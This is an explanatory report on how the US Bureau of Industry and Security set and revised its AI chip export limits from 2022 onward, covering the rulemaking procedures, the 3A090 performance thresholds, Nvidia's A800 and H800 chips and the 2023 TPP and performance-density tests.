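# How the United States revised its AI chip export limits through interim final rules, 2022 to 2025

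## What is a chip export limit, and how can BIS change one without asking first?

The United States limits which computer chips companies may sell abroad for use in artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 it has done so mainly by setting performance thresholds. A chip that reaches a threshold needs a government licence before anyone ships it to China or certain other countries, while a slightly weaker chip usually does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets these thresholds. It writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

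BIS has revised these limits, and the conditions around them, several times in four years. It has mostly used interim final rules, which it can make law before asking for public comments. The speed of this procedure matters because chip designers have built products to fit just under the limits, and BIS has moved the limits in response.

### Lists, licences and exceptions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave the President the power to control these exports. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the President exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists ECRA as one of several such statutes, alongside the Arms Export Control Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

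The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and amends. Their core is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced computing chips have the code 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Entries for related software have a D in place of the A, and those for technical know-how have an E. BIS sets a chip limit by writing a number into the text of 3A090. Exporters calculate their chip's figures and compare them with that text to determine whether the entry covers the chip.

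Whether a chip needs an export licence depends on its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created entry 3A090 with a licence requirement aimed at China. BIS put a class of less powerful chips into an older entry, 3A991, which requires a licence for far fewer destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. A year later, it extended the 3A090 requirement to most countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, its lists of countries of concern. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

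The requirement also applies to chips that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules that BIS added in 2022, a chip made in Taiwan, for example, falls under the EAR if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment is a product of such technology. In practice, this covers nearly all advanced AI chips.

A licence requirement differs from a ban because the exporter can apply for permission. BIS decides under a review policy set out in the EAR, and these policies vary enough that sales to two buyers under the same numerical limit can have nearly opposite chances of approval. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. In a *case-by-case review*, they have no default answer and weigh the particulars. For some applications in 2022, BIS listed the level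 of the technology, the customers and the applicant's compliance plans as factors. In 2023 it added a presumption of approval for chips bound for the newly covered countries outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in D:5 or Macau.

A *licence exception* lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. In 2022 BIS left only three exceptions available for 3A090 chips, covering repairs to equipment that had reached its location lawfully, software updates for such equipment, and shipments by or to the US government.

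BIS can therefore tighten or loosen a control without changing its numerical limit. It loosened one this way in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy for certain chips going to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### What the numbers measure

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly as the model processes huge quantities of text or images. A single chip would take far too long, so developers split the work among thousands of chips. The chips must exchange results after each round of adjustments before they can continue, so slow links between them leave expensive chips idle. A regulator who wants to hold back training can therefore limit the speed of each chip, the speed of the links, or both.

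*Operations per second* is the usual measure of a chip's own speed. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, and AI chips perform trillions of them each second. The count means little without the *bit length*, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while an 8-bit number can take only 256. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less work to process, so the same chip can often do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

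A chip might perform 100 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 200 trillion at 8 bits. Under a limit on operations alone, the same chip would have two different scores. Multiplying each figure, in trillions, by its bit length gives 1,600 in both cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a product of this kind in 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defined the product more fully and renamed it total processing performance (TPP), after a commenter pointed out that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry.

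*Interconnect bandwidth* is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. In 2022, BIS called it the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate". It counts traffic in both directions, so a chip that can send 200 gigabytes a second while receiving another 200 has a rate of 400.

The *die* is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. A buyer who cannot get one large, fast chip might link several small ones, and a limit on density can cover those too.

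*Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which a chip can read and write stored data. Arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them, and the chip has to read a trained model's weights repeatedly when the model answers questions. Makers of AI chips therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor.

### From draft to law

Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The agency drafts a rule and, if the rule is significant enough, sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations and gathers other departments' views. The agency then publishes the draft as a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments, often for 30 or 60 days. It revises the text, answers the main objections and publishes a final version, which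 normally takes effect at least 30 days later. A company that stands to lose from the rule therefore hears about it months ahead, and can argue its case and stockpile goods before the rule takes effect.

With an interim final rule, public comments come after the rule takes effect. The rule is drafted out of public view, though with some outside help. Before the 2022 rule, BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, through which industry experts advise it, and in 2023 one of these committees worked closely with BIS on the definition of TPP. Other departments can also write the rule. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 interim final rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

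BIS can also withdraw a draft rule during review. On 26 February 2026, it sent OIRA a rule to replace parts of its January 2025 chip controls. OIRA announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn the rule (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

If the draft is approved, the Office of the Federal Register puts the text on public inspection, usually a few days before it appears in the Federal Register. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the November 2026 rule went on public inspection on the 16th and was published and took effect on the 19th, so exporters had three days to read it before it applied to them. Comments were due by 19 January 2027.

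BIS released its first rule on 7 October 2022, and the controls on chipmaking equipment took effect the same day, six days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Limits on what Americans may do to support advanced chip production in China followed on 12 October, and the new rules on foreign-made chips on 21 October. Exporters with goods already at the dock or in transit on 7 October had a month to complete the shipment. In 2023 BIS allowed about 30 days before most provisions took effect, and explained that a longer wait would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

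Despite its name, an interim final rule has full legal force from its effective date. It doesn't need an expiry date, and it stays in the EAR until BIS amends or removes it. BIS also has no deadline for answering the comments. For example, BIS published a separate interim rule, on affiliates of companies it has blacklisted, in September 2025 and then suspended it. More than thirteen months after publication, BIS extended the suspension in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), stating that it had not considered the comments and would take them up in later rulemakings.

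### The two exemptions

BIS can change a limit before asking for public comment because Congress exempted it from much of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The October 2023 rule cites two grounds, in the same words as the 2022 rule.

The broader exemption comes from section 1762 of ECRA, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Administrative procedure*. It frees functions under ECRA from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5. Section 553 requires agencies to publish a proposal, take comments and delay a rule's effective date. Sections 554 to 559 deal largely with hearings and decisions in individual cases. Sections 701 to 706 govern judicial review, and courts ordinarily use them to strike down agency rules that are arbitrary or procedurally defective.

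The other ground is in the APA itself, which exempts a rule from section 553 insofar as it involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. This exemption only frees an agency from the duty to propose a rule and wait. If BIS relied on it alone, a chip company could still sue under the judicial review chapter and argue that a limit was arbitrary. Section 1762 also blocks that suit. BIS wrote that section 1762 was sufficient by itself, so it presumably cited the second exemption as a backup.

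A company can still challenge BIS in court on narrow grounds, by arguing that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Federal Express made the second argument against BIS's practice of penalising carriers that had unknowingly moved controlled goods, but the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in 2022. Section 1762 also makes an exception for certain penalty proceedings, so a company that BIS accuses of a violation has more procedural protection than one that objects to a new limit.

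BIS can also skip some of the analysis usually required for a new rule. In 2022 it declared that its rule was not a "significant regulatory action" under the executive order on regulatory review, because the rule concerned a military or foreign affairs function. This exempted the rule from the order's usual requirement to assess costs and benefits. In 2023 BIS prepared no analysis of the effects on small businesses, since the law requires one only when an agency has to publish a proposal first.

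Congress kept more oversight for itself than it left to the courts. Another part of section 1762 requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain its intent and rationale. The committees should therefore hear of a new chip limit before the industry does. ECRA also requires a yearly report to Congress that covers how the controls affect American scientific and technological leadership.

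The Congressional Review Act also requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and to GAO, and lets Congress cancel a rule by joint resolution. The act is in a different chapter of title 5 from those listed in section 1762. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) applied it to a May 2025 press release in which the Commerce Department said it would not enforce one of its chip rules and planned to rescind it. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the decision counted the instruction not to enforce as a rule under the act, but not the planned rescission, because the department had not yet taken the formal steps to carry it out. BIS can therefore skip public comment on a rule and still have to report it to Congress, even when the rule takes the form of a press release.

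### The route BIS declined in 2022

ECRA does require the government to seek public comment first in one case. Section 1758 directs the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and to control their export. The process for identifying them must "include a notice and comment period", according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. Section 1762 does not obviously remove this requirement, because it lifts duties that come from the APA, and this one comes from ECRA.

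In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided a notice and comment period by issuing its rule under ECRA's general authority over exports instead of section 1758. Congress had not required notice and comment for rules issued under that general authority. In the part of the rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions and said it would not publish the rule as a section 1758 rule because that would include a notice and comment period.

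BIS also sometimes moved quickly under section 1758. Less than eight weeks earlier, it had used that section to control four technologies in an interim final rule, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). Two were materials for high-power electronics, one was a combustion technology for turbine engines, and the last was software for designing chips with a new type of transistor. BIS also invoked section 1762 in that rule and put the controls on the materials and the engine technology into force at once. It took comments only on the design software control, for 30 days, and waited 60 days before that control began, because its advisory committees had recommended doing so.

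The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had already agreed in December 2021 to control those four technologies, and BIS described a regular process for identifying such technologies with input from industry and other governments. The October controls on AI chips were unilateral. If BIS had asked for comments first, it would have had to do more of the groundwork itself, in public, while Chinese customers could keep buying the chips.

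### One interim rule after another

BIS received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. Some commenters asked BIS to consult industry in depth before issuing a final rule, and one wrote that BIS used to seek outside advice before publishing and should do so again. BIS replied that this commenter was probably thinking of an earlier reform, when it proposed rules for goods moving over from the State Department's arms controls. Those goods were already controlled, so there was no hurry. Before that reform, BIS wrote, it had issued the vast majority of its rules as direct final or interim final rules.

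Other comments did change the text. Several people found the calculations in 3A090 unclear. BIS had considered publishing a practitioner's guide to them, but decided to rewrite the entry instead. The best argument for interim final rules is that a control is already in effect while BIS finds out what is wrong with it.

But BIS put these answers into another interim final rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, with comments due by 18 December. Some people had hoped to be heard before a final rule, but the general public again had no chance to comment on the new limits before BIS issued them, so comments on one set of limits could shape only the next set.

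In April 2024 BIS corrected what it called inadvertent errors in the October 2023 rules, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). Its next interim rule was *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It added a control on high-bandwidth memory and took effect on 2 December, three days before publication, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

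In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added a control on the weights of certain AI models. BIS gave companies more time to comply with this rule. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted that comments were due on 15 May, the same day exporters had to comply with most of it. BIS could hardly have answered the comments before then. A day after the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued another interim rule, this one on the checks that companies must make when they handle advanced chips.

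Two days before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The rule stayed in the printed regulations for another eighteen months. Companies were unsure which older requirements still applied, and BIS settled one such question with guidance on 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance confirmed that the licence requirement of November 2023 still covered foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

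### Is-informed letters

Even an interim final rule takes time to draft, clear with other departments and publish. BIS can act faster on particular companies by sending an is-informed letter, in which it tells a company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement binds that company without any change to the published rules. The name comes from the EAR, under which an exporter needs a licence if BIS has informed it that one is required.

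The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included one such power in the October 2022 rule, alongside new controls on supercomputers and chip factories in China. BIS may require a licence to export any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to a particular end user if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will be used in, or diverted to, one of the restricted activities. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give a company specific notice of this requirement. The notice can be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days. A company that has received no notice must still obey the published controls.

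BIS can also give this notice to everyone at once by publishing it in the Federal Register. In 2022 it used this method to tell all "U.S. persons", a term that covers American citizens and companies, that they now needed a licence to provide certain kinds of support for advanced chip production in China.

A letter to a single company is even faster, but it does not change the number in 3A090, and a competitor with a similar chip may keep selling until it gets its own letter. BIS does not publish the letters in the Federal Register, so outsiders often learn of one only when a listed company discloses it to investors. A letter can hold back a particular product for a while, but a limit that applies to every exporter has to go into the EAR. BIS has issued the following rules and notices for that purpose.

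| Date | Form | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Interim final rule | First limits for AI chips, in new entry 3A090; in force in stages from 7 to 21 October |
| 25 October 2023 | Interim final rule | Limits rewritten around TPP, with more countries covered; in force 17 November 2023 |
| 4 April 2024 | Correcting rule | Errors in the October 2023 rules fixed |
| 5 December 2024 | Interim final rule | Control on high-bandwidth memory; in force 2 December, with later compliance for some items |
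| 15 January 2025 | Interim final rule | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights |
| 16 January 2025 | Interim final rule | Due diligence procedures for advanced chips |
| 13 May 2025 | Announcement | AI Diffusion Rule not to be enforced |
| 15 January 2026 | Final rule | Case-by-case review for certain chips to China and Macau |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance | November 2023 licence requirement still applies to D:5 and Macau companies abroad |
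| 19 November 2026 | Interim final rule | Control on remote access to chips; AI Diffusion Rule formally rescinded |

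## What did the October 2022 rule measure, and how did the A800 and H800 pass under it?

BIS applied its first AI chip limits to two companies before it applied them to everyone. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before releasing the October rule, it told the American chip designer Nvidia that exports of certain chips to China, Hong Kong and Russia now needed a licence. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) quotes the filing in which Nvidia disclosed this to investors. The notice covered the A100, which Nvidia was already selling for AI data centres, and its successor, the H100, which was not yet on sale. It also covered Nvidia's DGX computers, which contain these chips.

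Nvidia's rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) received similar instructions. AMD said it could no longer ship its MI250 chip to China without a licence but believed its MI100 was unaffected, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022).

The notice to Nvidia also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and "chip-to-chip I/O performance", the speed of its links to other chips (Converge Digest, 2022). Nvidia therefore knew the form of the test six weeks before the rest of the industry did. It also had a strong reason to study the test, because its forecast for the quarter included about $400 million of sales to China that might now need licences.

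BIS had sent is-informed letters. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced BIS's power to send them to section 744.21 of the EAR, which applies when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user in China, Russia or a few other countries. The firm added that BIS rarely used such letters. The letter to Nvidia disrupted development of the H100 as well as sales, because Nvidia did some of that work in China. According to a second filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022), the government soon authorised the exports Nvidia needed to finish the chip. It also let Nvidia make the exports it needed to support American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023.

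The letters did not bind companies that bought the same chips and built them into computers. When someone raised this gap at BIS's public briefing on the October rule, Kendler would not comment on whether BIS had sent any letters, but confirmed that 21 October was the last day to ship such computers to China without a licence (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

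### The text of 3A090

The October rule turned the test from the letters into an entry on the control list. As BIS first wrote it, 3A090 covered a chip only if the chip met both of these conditions:

- It had, or was "programmable to have", an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its inputs and outputs to and from other chips except volatile memories.
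- Its processing performance in TOPS, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

TOPS stands for tera (trillion) operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two examples of chips exactly at the second threshold, one that performs 600 TOPS at 8 bits and one that performs 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

The words "programmable to have" prevented companies from avoiding the first condition by selling a chip with some links switched off in software and letting the customer switch them back on. The exception for volatile memories excluded traffic between a processor and its working memory, including any high-bandwidth memory beside it, so the 2022 entry set no limit on memory bandwidth.

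A chip could reach 4,800 in several ways. Most AI chips have digital processors that execute instructions, and exporters multiplied the speed of these processors by their bit length. BIS wrote a separate paragraph for "primitive computational units" that work without instructions, such as circuits that only multiply and add. Analogue units have no bit length, so exporters multiplied their speed by 8. A final paragraph added the scores of all these units, so a designer could not avoid the limit by dividing a chip's arithmetic among several kinds of circuit.

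Under the entry's technical notes, exporters had to use the highest rate theoretically possible with every unit running at once, and to assume that this was the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. If a chip scored differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counted. Some AI chips can skip zeros in the data, and their makers advertise a higher speed for these "sparse" calculations, but BIS counted only the speed without this shortcut.

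### Why BIS may have chosen a two-part test

Kendler explained at the briefing that BIS had drawn its controls narrowly, around the chips and activities of greatest concern, to minimize the effect on ordinary trade. The chip limits applied only to chips that were very powerful and could also send data to other chips very quickly.

Much of the October rule dealt with supercomputers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked to the design of nuclear weapons and missiles as well as to AI. BIS later described a typical supercomputer as thousands of processor cores working in parallel in one place, with a high-speed interconnect. Training a large AI model takes a similar machine.

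Either condition alone would have caught products that BIS had less reason to restrict. A powerful graphics card for video games does a lot of arithmetic, but its owner rarely connects it to hundreds of others. The chip inside a network switch moves huge amounts of data but calculates very little. BIS told one commenter that it had never intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment. Requiring both conditions kept many of these products out of 3A090.

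The drawback was that designers could keep a chip out of 3A090 by missing just one of its two conditions, however far the chip exceeded the other. A chip with links of 599 gigabytes per second could perform any amount of arithmetic without falling under the entry.

BIS used "or" elsewhere in the same rule. It placed less powerful chips in paragraph 3A991.p if they performed 8 TOPS or more, or had a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second or more. A designer could not take a chip out of that category by slowing its links alone. But 3A991.p required no licence for ordinary sales to China, so BIS could draw it broadly without restricting much trade. A chip that no longer met the 3A090 criteria usually fell under 3A991.p, and its maker could sell it in China.

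### The trouble with counting operations

Exporters had difficulty applying the arithmetic condition because BIS had not defined "operations." Commenters pointed out that there were several ways to calculate TOPS.

One problem was determining the bit length, which the technical notes defined as the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation. AI chips often multiply short numbers and add the products into a longer running total to limit rounding errors. For example, the H100's generation of chips adds the products of 8-bit numbers in 22-bit registers, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. If the running total counts as an output, the bit length is 22 instead of 8, and the chip's score nearly triples.

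This choice could decide whether a chip near the threshold needed a licence. Suppose a chip performs 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and adds the results into 32-bit totals. Its score is 3,200 if the exporter uses the length of the inputs and 6,400 if the exporter uses the length of the totals. BIS's example of 300 trillion operations "at 16 bits" suggests using the inputs, but the wording of the note supports using the totals.

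The formula for primitive computational units was similarly unclear. BIS credited such a unit with 2N − 1 operations each time it used N inputs to update an output. A unit that multiplies four inputs by four stored weights and adds the results performs four multiplications and three additions. That makes seven operations, which matches the formula if N is 4. But the note also counted each adjustable weight as an input. Taken literally, this makes N equal to 8 and the number of operations 15. Two chips doing the same arithmetic could then get very different scores, depending on whether their circuits executed instructions.

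In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published replies to comments that raised other difficulties. BIS had included "bit-manipulation" among the operations that counted, and one commenter thought this could cover almost any data processing. Another asked about programmable chips, which have no fixed ability to calculate or communicate until someone configures them. A third wanted a note explaining how to add up the transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs.

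When someone at the 2022 briefing asked for a technical contact who could clarify undefined terms, Kendler replied that people should submit their questions as comments on the rule. BIS published its answers a year after releasing the rule. Until then, exporters whose chips were close to the 4,800 threshold had to interpret the rule themselves or ask BIS individually.

### From the A100 to the H800

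The A100 only just met both conditions. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021), a paper on training methods, lists the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second. That speed is for 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4 per cent above the threshold. The A100 connects to other chips through NVLink, Nvidia's own technology, which the paper lists at 600 gigabytes per second (300 in each direction), exactly at the other threshold.

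Nvidia could in principle have kept the A100 outside 3A090 by slightly reducing its arithmetic speed. At 299 trillion operations per second, the chip would have scored 4,784 and could have kept its full link speed. But this would have exposed Nvidia to disputes about how to count operations. A chip with links well below 600 gigabytes per second was outside 3A090 regardless of how its operations were counted.

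On 7 November 2022, a month after BIS released the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip, the A800, in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) had found Chinese websites advertising servers that contained it. Nvidia had slowed the chip's links to 400 gigabytes per second, a third less than the A100's rate, according to a distributor's specifications. The A800 kept the A100's computing performance, so it still scored 4,992 on the rule's measure of arithmetic.

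Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. The second claim addresses the rule's phrase "programmable to have". Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment.

Nvidia also said that the A800 had gone into production "in Q3". If it meant the calendar quarter, production began by 30 September, at least a week before BIS released the rule. If it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended later in October, production could have begun after the release. Nvidia could have been ready in either case, because it knew from the August letter that BIS would look at both performance and links.

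The H100 exceeded both thresholds by much more. Gwennap wrote in *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* that it tripled the A100's peak performance, and its NVLink connections run at 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made a version for China called the H800. The company's report for the quarter ending in April 2023 listed the A800 and H800 as alternative products that it had sold in China without needing licences (NVIDIA, 2023).

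Press reports have given different speeds for the H800's links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* settles the question, because its authors ran a large cluster of these chips and designed their software around the links. The paper states that Nvidia reduced the NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the regulations. It also uses a figure of 200, which is the speed in one direction. Some press reports may disagree because they confused one-way and two-way speeds.

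The rule counted all of a chip's connections, including NVLink. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GTC 2022 Keynote Coverage Crazy New Data Center Gear* (2022) lists another 128 gigabytes per second on the H100 for PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the rest of the computer. If the H800 kept this PCIe bandwidth, its total was 528 gigabytes per second, still below 600.

The DeepSeek paper also gives enough data to calculate the H800's arithmetic score. Each chip averaged 432 trillion operations per second in training, which the engineers report as 43.73 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The peak is therefore about 988 trillion operations per second, and the score is about 15,800.

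| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Bits × TOPS (limit 4,800) | NVLink, gigabytes per second (limit 600) | Under 3A090 in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 988 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 988 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800 did not need a licence for export to China, although it could do arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, which did need one. Nvidia could have widened this gap with each new generation of chips, as long as it kept the speed of the links between chips below the threshold.

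Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers. This made no difference under 3A090, because the chip's slower links already put it outside that entry. The reduction may have had more to do with the rule's separate control on supercomputers in China, which applied to machines capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits within a certain volume. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, but AI developers lost little because they mostly train their models on 16-bit or shorter numbers.

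### What slower links cost in training

Suppose a group of chips calculates for 100 milliseconds, and each chip must then exchange 12 gigabytes with the others before it can continue. The exchange takes 20 milliseconds at the A100's 600 gigabytes per second and 30 milliseconds at the A800's 400. The whole step therefore takes 130 milliseconds on the A800 instead of 120, about 8 per cent longer. If the chips can begin their next calculation while the data is still moving, some or all of this delay disappears. The slowdown from slower links depends on how much data a training method moves and how much of that movement engineers can overlap with calculation.

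The faster a chip computes relative to its links, the harder it is to keep busy. An A100 can perform about 520 operations in the time its links take to move one byte, and an A800 about 780. The figure is about 1,100 for the H100 and nearly 2,500 for the H800. If a method needs fewer operations per byte moved than the chip's figure, the chip will have to wait for data unless engineers can reduce the amount moved.

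DeepSeek's engineers had to deal with this when they trained their model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the cluster as a set of servers with eight chips each. NVLink connected the chips inside a server, and InfiniBand, a fast type of network, connected the servers.

First, the engineers avoided *tensor parallelism*, a common way of dividing a model among chips. It splits the calculations within a single layer, so the chips have to combine their partial results before they can go on, which is inefficient over slow links. The engineers reduced the model's memory use until they could train it without this technique. They relied partly on *pipeline parallelism*, which gives each group of chips its own set of layers, so the chips only need to pass on the results at the end of their set. They also scheduled the work so that chips calculated on one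 batch of data while sending another.

They then compensated for the slower NVLink with a better network between servers. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, each server had eight InfiniBand cards, one per chip. Each card could carry 50 gigabytes per second in one direction, a quarter of what the H800's NVLink could carry.

The engineers also adapted the model's design. Each DeepSeek-V3 layer that uses specialised sub-networks called experts has 256 of them, and sends every token (a word or piece of a word) to eight. If those eight experts were on eight different servers, the token would cross the slower network eight times. The engineers therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crossed the network once for each server, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside.

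These measures diverted up to 20 of each H800's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do its calculations, to communication during training. They also made the software more complicated, and a company with less skilled engineers might have lost more performance.

DeepSeek reached 43.73 per cent of the H800's peak, which shows that large-scale training on the chip was practical. Measuring how much the slower links reduced performance would require the same training run on H100s. The figure also somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because the engineers measured against the 16-bit peak but did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip is about twice as fast.

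Slow links can matter more when a model like this one is serving users. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that a system with one expert per chip could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user over their InfiniBand network, because every token must travel to its experts and back in each layer. The limit rose to about 1,200 with a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Both figures are theoretical maximums that leave out many practical delays.

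Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters in 2022 that the A800's slower links were a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. But a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that certain chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explained that Nvidia had acted legally in designing its chips around the interconnect condition. BIS removed that condition in October 2023 and based the new limits on total processing performance and performance density.

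## How do total processing performance and performance density work, and which chips do they catch?

In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect condition from 3A090, so a designer could no longer keep a chip outside the entry by reducing its interconnect speed. BIS kept the arithmetic threshold of 4,800 but defined the measure more clearly, as total processing performance (TPP). It also added limits on performance density, which cover some chips with a TPP far below 4,800.

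The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) contradicted itself about the interconnect condition. When a commenter asked how to add up the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", but the revised entry contains no transfer rate. A transfer rate appears only in 3A991.p, the entry for less powerful chips, where the threshold is still 150 gigabytes per second. Exporters classify chips by the text of the entry, not by BIS's replies to comments, so the condition no longer applies. The reply was probably left over from an earlier draft. Note 3 of the revised entry also refers to a Note 4 that doesn't exist, which appears to be another leftover.

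### How to calculate TPP

The technical notes to 3A090 give this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that a processing unit can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is how neural networks do most of their arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore often take the operations per second from a datasheet and multiply them by the bit length, as under the 2022 rule.

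The new definition settled most of the disputes about counting. Bit length now means the length of the longest input to the multiplication, so the length of the running total no longer matters. The chip that added 16-bit results into 32-bit totals, which could have scored either 3,200 or 6,400 under the 2022 wording, now has a TPP of 3,200. Because only multiply-accumulate computations count, exporters no longer have to decide whether "bit-manipulation" covers ordinary data processing. BIS also dropped the separate formula for primitive computational units. The new entry covers chips with at least one digital processing unit and has no special rule for analogue ones.

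Exporters must still use the chip's highest theoretical score, based on its "dense" speed, which is its speed without skipping zeros. Suppose a company advertises a chip at 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second on sparse data, and the chip manages 200 trillion on dense data. Its TPP is 1,600, not the 3,200 that the sparse figure would give.

Counting all processing units can matter for a chip close to a threshold. If a chip's main AI circuits score 2,300 and its other processing units add 150, the total is 2,450, which exceeds a designer's target maximum of 2,400.

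### Why BIS added density

Designers could easily have avoided a limit on TPP alone by dividing a chip into smaller ones. If a chip that scored 6,000 needed a licence, a designer could offer three chips that scored 2,000 each, and a buyer could install all three in one computer.

Buying more of the same chip raises the buyer's total TPP but doesn't change the performance density. If each of three chips has a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of silicon, its density is 2,000 ÷ 300, or about 6.7. Together they have a TPP of 6,000 and 900 square millimetres of silicon, so their combined density is also about 6.7. A density limit therefore applies equally to one large chip with those totals and to the three smaller ones.

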